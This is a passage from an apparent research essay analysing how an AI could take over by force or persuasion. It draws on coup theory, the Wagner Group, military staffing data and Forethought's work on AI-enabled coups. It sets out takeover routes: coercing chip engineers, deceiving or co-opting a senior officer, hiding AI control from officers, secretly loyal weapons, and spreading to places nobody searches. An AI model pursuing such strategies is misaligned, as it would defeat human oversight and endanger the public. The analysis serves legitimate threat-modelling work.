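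Seizing hardware gives an AI a few years before production lead times matter again. If AI chips last five to seven years, as estimated, an evenly aged stock of them would fall to about half after three years without replacements. A fab begun on the day of the seizure might just be starting production by then. The AI would probably prefer to seize a working fab, but the fab is of little use without its engineers. They could be coerced, but coercion works badly when nobody can see how hard people are working. If the share of chips that work drops from 51% to 26%, the cause could be dust, a valve, or an engineer who has quietly stopped trying, and the AI would have to know a great deal about chipmaking to tell which.

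Even Musk, who has as much money as anyone and no need to hide, faces a milder version of the same dependence. TSMC is discussing whether it could use capacity at his Terafab plant, and according to 张, Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any such factory itself. But TSMC's engineers make chips every day for customers they have never met. An AI with a registered company, a chip design and a few years to wait could become one of those customers, and the engineers would not have to know it existed.

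## Armed force and how fast people can supply it

An AI could buy chips from engineers who never learn that it exists, but it could not buy a ready-made army that way. It would have to recruit and train soldiers or win over an existing force. Raising a new force takes months or years and a great deal of management, whereas winning one over can take a day, and its own officers and clerks then keep running it.

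### Raising a new army

Teaching people to shoot is the quick part of building an armed force. Basic training in the US Army lasts ten weeks, and an infantry soldier's full initial training lasts 22. The force also needs people to feed, supply, pay and direct those soldiers. An armoured brigade has about 4,040 soldiers, but fielding one takes about 16,330 people, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021). The larger figure includes the units that supply and repair the brigade and its share of the people who handle recruiting, training and administration. Including them raises the annual running cost from $690 million to $3.16 billion.

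McGrath (2007), in *The Other End of the Spear*, sorted the units of US forces from the First World War to Iraq by function. Since 1941, combat units have made up 25% to 39% of a deployed force, so a force with 10,000 combat soldiers has numbered roughly 26,000 to 40,000. Headquarters took up 16% to 38%. Much of their work is planning, reporting and passing on orders, which an AI with many copies could probably take over. Logistics and life support took up 36% to 57%, and the AI would still need people for work such as driving trucks. At best it could replace perhaps a third of the force, and to do so it would have to do the army's planning itself.

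An army can also buy some of its support. The United States used so many civilian contractors in Iraq in 2005 that its military logistics units shrank. But the contractors usually stayed on bases that soldiers guarded. When McGrath included the contractors and the support base in Kuwait in his count, three-quarters of the force was doing something other than fighting.

States expand their armies slowly, even when they already have barracks and instructors. *CBO's Interactive Force Structure Tool*, which estimates the cost of changes to US forces, uses five years as the default time for a change. It also limits the size of the changes users can try, because most types of major combat unit have not grown very rapidly in recent history.

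War speeds up mobilization. In September 2022 Russia began calling up 300,000 reservists, and within six weeks its defence minister declared the call-up finished, though by his own count 218,000 of them were still training. The United States assembled more than 300,000 troops for the 1991 Gulf War in less than 180 days, but they were already in organized units and about half of the active army had to move, whereas the AI would have no existing army.

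### The Wagner Group

The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company founded by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, is the best-known recent example of a private force that grew quickly. Wikipedia's *Wagner Group* gives its size as 250 in 2014, 8,000 in April 2022 and more than 50,000 in December 2022. On those figures, it doubled about every three months from April to December 2022, a pace that robot factories seemed unable to match.

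The figure of 50,000 matches the estimate of US official John Kirby, who put the force in Ukraine at 10,000 contractors and 40,000 convicts. Others put the total at about 20,000. The company's records make the higher figure more plausible, at least as a count of everyone who served. Mediazona (2024) and the BBC obtained documents on payments to the families of more than 20,000 fighters who died between January 2022 and August 2023.

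Money alone had never made Wagner grow as fast as it did once the state let it recruit prisoners. In 2018 it had at least 3,602 combatants on its payroll and paid them an average of $4,240 a month, according to Meduza's *Russian journalists dig up employment records showing that the Wagner PMC employs* (2018). Four years later it had roughly twice as many combatants. The increase came when the state let Prigozhin tour dozens of penal colonies to recruit, as Ukrainian Prism describes, and President Putin pardoned prisoners who signed up. Wagner also used the armed forces' infrastructure and relied on the defence ministry for shells. Putin later said the state had spent 86 billion roubles on Wagner's wages and bonuses in a single year.

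Wagner did much worse without that backing. In February 2018 its fighters led an attack on a Syrian oil field where US troops were stationed. The defenders killed 200 to 300 of the attackers, including an estimated 100 from Wagner, according to CISAC, a research centre at Stanford.

Recruiting convicts didn't reduce the need for managers. Commanders held 15% of the positions in the personnel data behind New America's *Paramilitary Paper Trails*, compared with 10% in the hierarchy of supervisors described earlier. An assault detachment had nine units, including three assault platoons with four squads each, so it needed at least 22 commanders, not counting deputies.

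The company also kept careful accounts. It paid about 108 billion roubles to the families of the dead, or roughly five million each, the same amount it was reportedly paying in 2018. Recruits could therefore believe the offer. But keeping records also puts covert groups at risk of exposure, and journalists later used the numbers on recruits' dog tags to work out how many prisoners had gone to the front.

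More than 19,500 Wagner fighters died in the battle for the town of Bakhmut, and 17,000 of them were pardoned prisoners. An organizer can get away with managing recruits badly if its supply of them is nearly endless, as Wagner's was while it could recruit from prisons.

Prigozhin, the hired manager, then rebelled. He had spent months publicly insulting Russia's military leaders, and in June 2023 the defence ministry ordered volunteer fighters to sign contracts with it. Before the deadline, his men took the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow, but he called off the mutiny within a day. Hybrid CoE's *The rise and fall of the Wagner Group* (2024) describes the mutiny as ill-conceived and notes that Western sanctions had achieved little against the company before it. Prigozhin was dead within two months, and the state divided up his network.

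Anyone could watch Prigozhin's videos, so Russia did not lack monitoring. It had probably put off replacing him because it needed his men, and by the time it tried, they obeyed the man who had recruited them rather than the state that paid them. Russia had another army, but an AI whose only soldiers obeyed someone like Prigozhin would have no other force to use.

### Why ten soldiers can be enough

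Prigozhin met little resistance on the road, but hardly any of the regular army joined him. The political scientist Naunihal Singh has a theory of why officers join a coup or stay out of it. For his 2014 book *Seizing Power*, he compiled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and spent 300 hours interviewing participants.

Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are doing. Officers fear being on the losing side, and they also fear a civil war. In *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Democracy Paradox, 2022), he said that some officers had backed the side that seemed to be winning although they would have preferred the other. Earlier writers had treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election among officers.

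A line of algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose that ending up on the losing side costs an officer *L*, and that supporting plotters they dislike costs them *d*, whoever wins. If they think the coup will succeed with probability *q*, they do best to join when

*q* > 1/2 + *d* / (2*L*).

With *L* = 10 and *d* = 2, the officer joins if success looks more than 60% likely. A colleague who likes the plotters, with *d* = −2, joins above 40%. If the apparent chance of success rises from 30% to 70%, both change sides, so their politics affect their choice only when the outcome looks close. Each officer who joins also makes success more likely, which is why Australian Outlook highlights Singh's phrase "making a fact".

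Very small forces have therefore succeeded. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, lists coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and ten in Ghana. These are extreme cases, and French troops restored Gabon's president within days. But each group could take power without defeating the rest of the army, as long as it stayed in barracks.

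Reviewers have tested the theory against other cases, some from outside Singh's sample:

| Attempt | What the plotters had | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1936 | More than a thousand soldiers, central Tokyo, some sympathetic generals | The emperor ordered the army to put them down |
| Germany, 1944 | Senior officers, and uncertainty about whether Hitler was alive | The radio announced that he was |
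| Ghana, 1967 | Control of the message | Loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them |
| Spain, 1981 | Hostages in parliament | The king opposed them on television, in uniform |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Much more force than their opponents | Yeltsin's side convinced people that troops were deserting them |
| Turkey, 2016 | A major television station | President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks |

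The Soviet case is the best evidence for Singh, because the stronger side lost its nerve. Other cases fit his argument less well. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that in Ghana in 1967 loyalty mattered more than messaging. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, argues that ideology mattered in Germany and Japan, because plotters could not credibly claim wide support while Hitler lived or once the emperor had spoken. He also notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Singh seems right that expectations decide many coups, but beliefs about who deserves obedience help form those expectations.

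The success rate of one-half is also a poor guide to the chances of an attempt that somebody else decided to make. As Capozza points out in *When Coups Win*, plotters choose their moment, so the rate reflects how much risk they will accept. In his model, weight comes from arms, command and closeness to power, and the number of people alone adds nothing. Ten thousand people recruited from an errand marketplace would therefore be useless in a coup, however well an AI managed them.

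### Could persuasion alone do it?

If a coup depends on what officers expect of one another, a persuasive AI might seem to need no soldiers of its own. Forethought imagines an army where most people consult the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. This would work like seizing a radio station to announce a coup, but it would be more convincing because officers would already trust the AI for other advice. As a fairly simple remedy, Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one adviser can contradict another.

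An AI outside the army would find it harder. Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure whether people change their opinions, while an officer in Singh's theory sets opinions aside and tries to predict what colleagues will do. AI has done well in private conversation, but that is also the wrong medium because it doesn't create what game theorists call common knowledge. A broadcast does, since everybody hears the message and knows that everybody else has heard it too. Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019) connects this idea with Singh's work. Ten thousand separate messages can convince each officer that the others have agreed, but any officer who phones a friend will learn that the friend has not.

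Officers also look for people they know. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that real names and faces are a sign of confidence. An AI can imitate a general's face, but the real general may appear an hour later, as Erdoğan did after rumours that he had fled. Such a deception could work only if someone in uniform acted on it and made it true before it was exposed. Singh finds that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led from lower ranks.

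To obtain an armed force, an AI would probably need at least one senior officer, willing or deceived. That officer would manage the force for the AI and could turn against it, as Prigozhin did when he led the Wagner Group in a mutiny in 2023 after years of working for the Kremlin.

### What the AI would still have to run

A captured army comes with its own sergeants, cooks and payroll clerks, so *S*, the competence that recruits supply, is about as large as it can be. The AI would not have to know how to fuel a tank, for example. This case supports the removal claim more strongly than any other in the argument about takeover.

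*M*, the extra competence needed to manage people, is mostly political here. Officers obey a new ruler because they expect other officers to obey, and that expectation can change again as fast as it first did. In Burkina Faso, Lieutenant Colonel Damiba seized power in January 2022 amid anger about jihadist violence. Other officers overthrew him eight months later, saying he was fighting the jihadists badly. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024) finds that leaders who come to power through coups stay in power for significantly less time than incumbents who seized more power than the law allowed.

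Civilians can withdraw their help as well. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that gave way to more democratic rule because so much of society was unhappy with how it governed. A ruler who controls the army still needs tax officials, nurses and power engineers to come to work. They bring their own competence too, but the ruler has to give them a reason to use it and has to notice when they stop.

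An AI that ruled through a general would also have to hide its control from the officers. They accepted the general, and if they learned that the AI was giving the orders, each would have to guess again what the others would do.

The armies easiest to win over are the least useful for a global takeover. Coups hardly ever succeed in established democracies or entrenched dictatorships, and are most common in poorer countries with weak institutions. Those countries have few advanced chips and no chip factories. Forethought replies that rapid progress in AI could make one country so dominant that a coup there would effectively decide who controls the rest of the world. That may be right, but the country would probably be the United States or China, where a conventional coup would be extremely difficult.

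### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Forethought's main argument is that AI could remove this difficulty. Even dictators need soldiers to carry out orders, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Fully autonomous weapons would not need to be persuaded, and a head of state might have them built to obey one person. They might also have a secret loyalty that the developer planted and no test detected.

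Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed if just 10% of such weapons were secretly loyal and the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. This is Singh's mechanism without the guessing, because the designers would have decided in advance what most of the army would do.

*AI-enabled coups* deals mainly with people who use AI to seize power, but AI could seize power the same way. Forethought notes that plotters might rely on systems that only pretend to share their aims, and that these systems could later take power themselves. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the report adds that plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it.

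An armed force that replaces the soldiers who fire weapons still needs the people who support them, however. By the Congressional Budget Office's figures, a US squadron of 12 uncrewed Reaper drones has 380 military personnel of its own and requires 1,020 in all, or 85 per aircraft. Smaller and more autonomous drones would need fewer. Mechanics could still refuse to work long after the last pilot had gone, but their refusal would be a much weaker check than one with immediate effect, because the drones could fly until their engines wore out. Forethought assumes that robots will eventually do the repairs too, so how long mechanics are needed depends partly on how fast anyone can build those robots.

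An obedient machine army would also carry out a bad order that a sergeant might correct, so the removal claim fits human soldiers better than robots.

### A takeover without an army

An AI might not need armed force. Forethought mentions two peaceful routes to power, without claiming that either is plausible. A company with a monopoly on AI might grow so much faster than everyone else that it eventually owned most of a country, possibly without breaking any law. Or an extremely persuasive AI might talk people into handing over the government.

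Both routes depend on other people's soldiers and police. A company owns a factory only as long as somebody will evict trespassers for it, and a government that feels threatened can change the law. The reply must therefore assume that people will keep enforcing the AI's contracts even after they notice what is happening. There are some grounds for this, since complex antitrust cases often take years and a monopoly can be legal in the United States if it has done nothing anti-competitive. But in Forethought's own story about such a company, the government tries to break it up, and the chief executive responds with an army of tiny drones.

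People might also notice too late, as Karnofsky fears, or depend on the AI so heavily by then that switching it off would close the hospitals. Singh's theory suggests that alarmed officials may also each wait for the others to act. The AI would then not have to convince anyone that it was harmless, as long as each official believed that nobody else was worried.

That belief would be fragile. A president can end the waiting with one broadcast, as the Spanish king did, and the police and the army already have orders to follow the president. Cutting the power to a data centre also takes far fewer people than a coup. The peaceful route is most plausible if the leader who would give the broadcast asks the AI to write it, or if the AI has already spread to places nobody knows to search.
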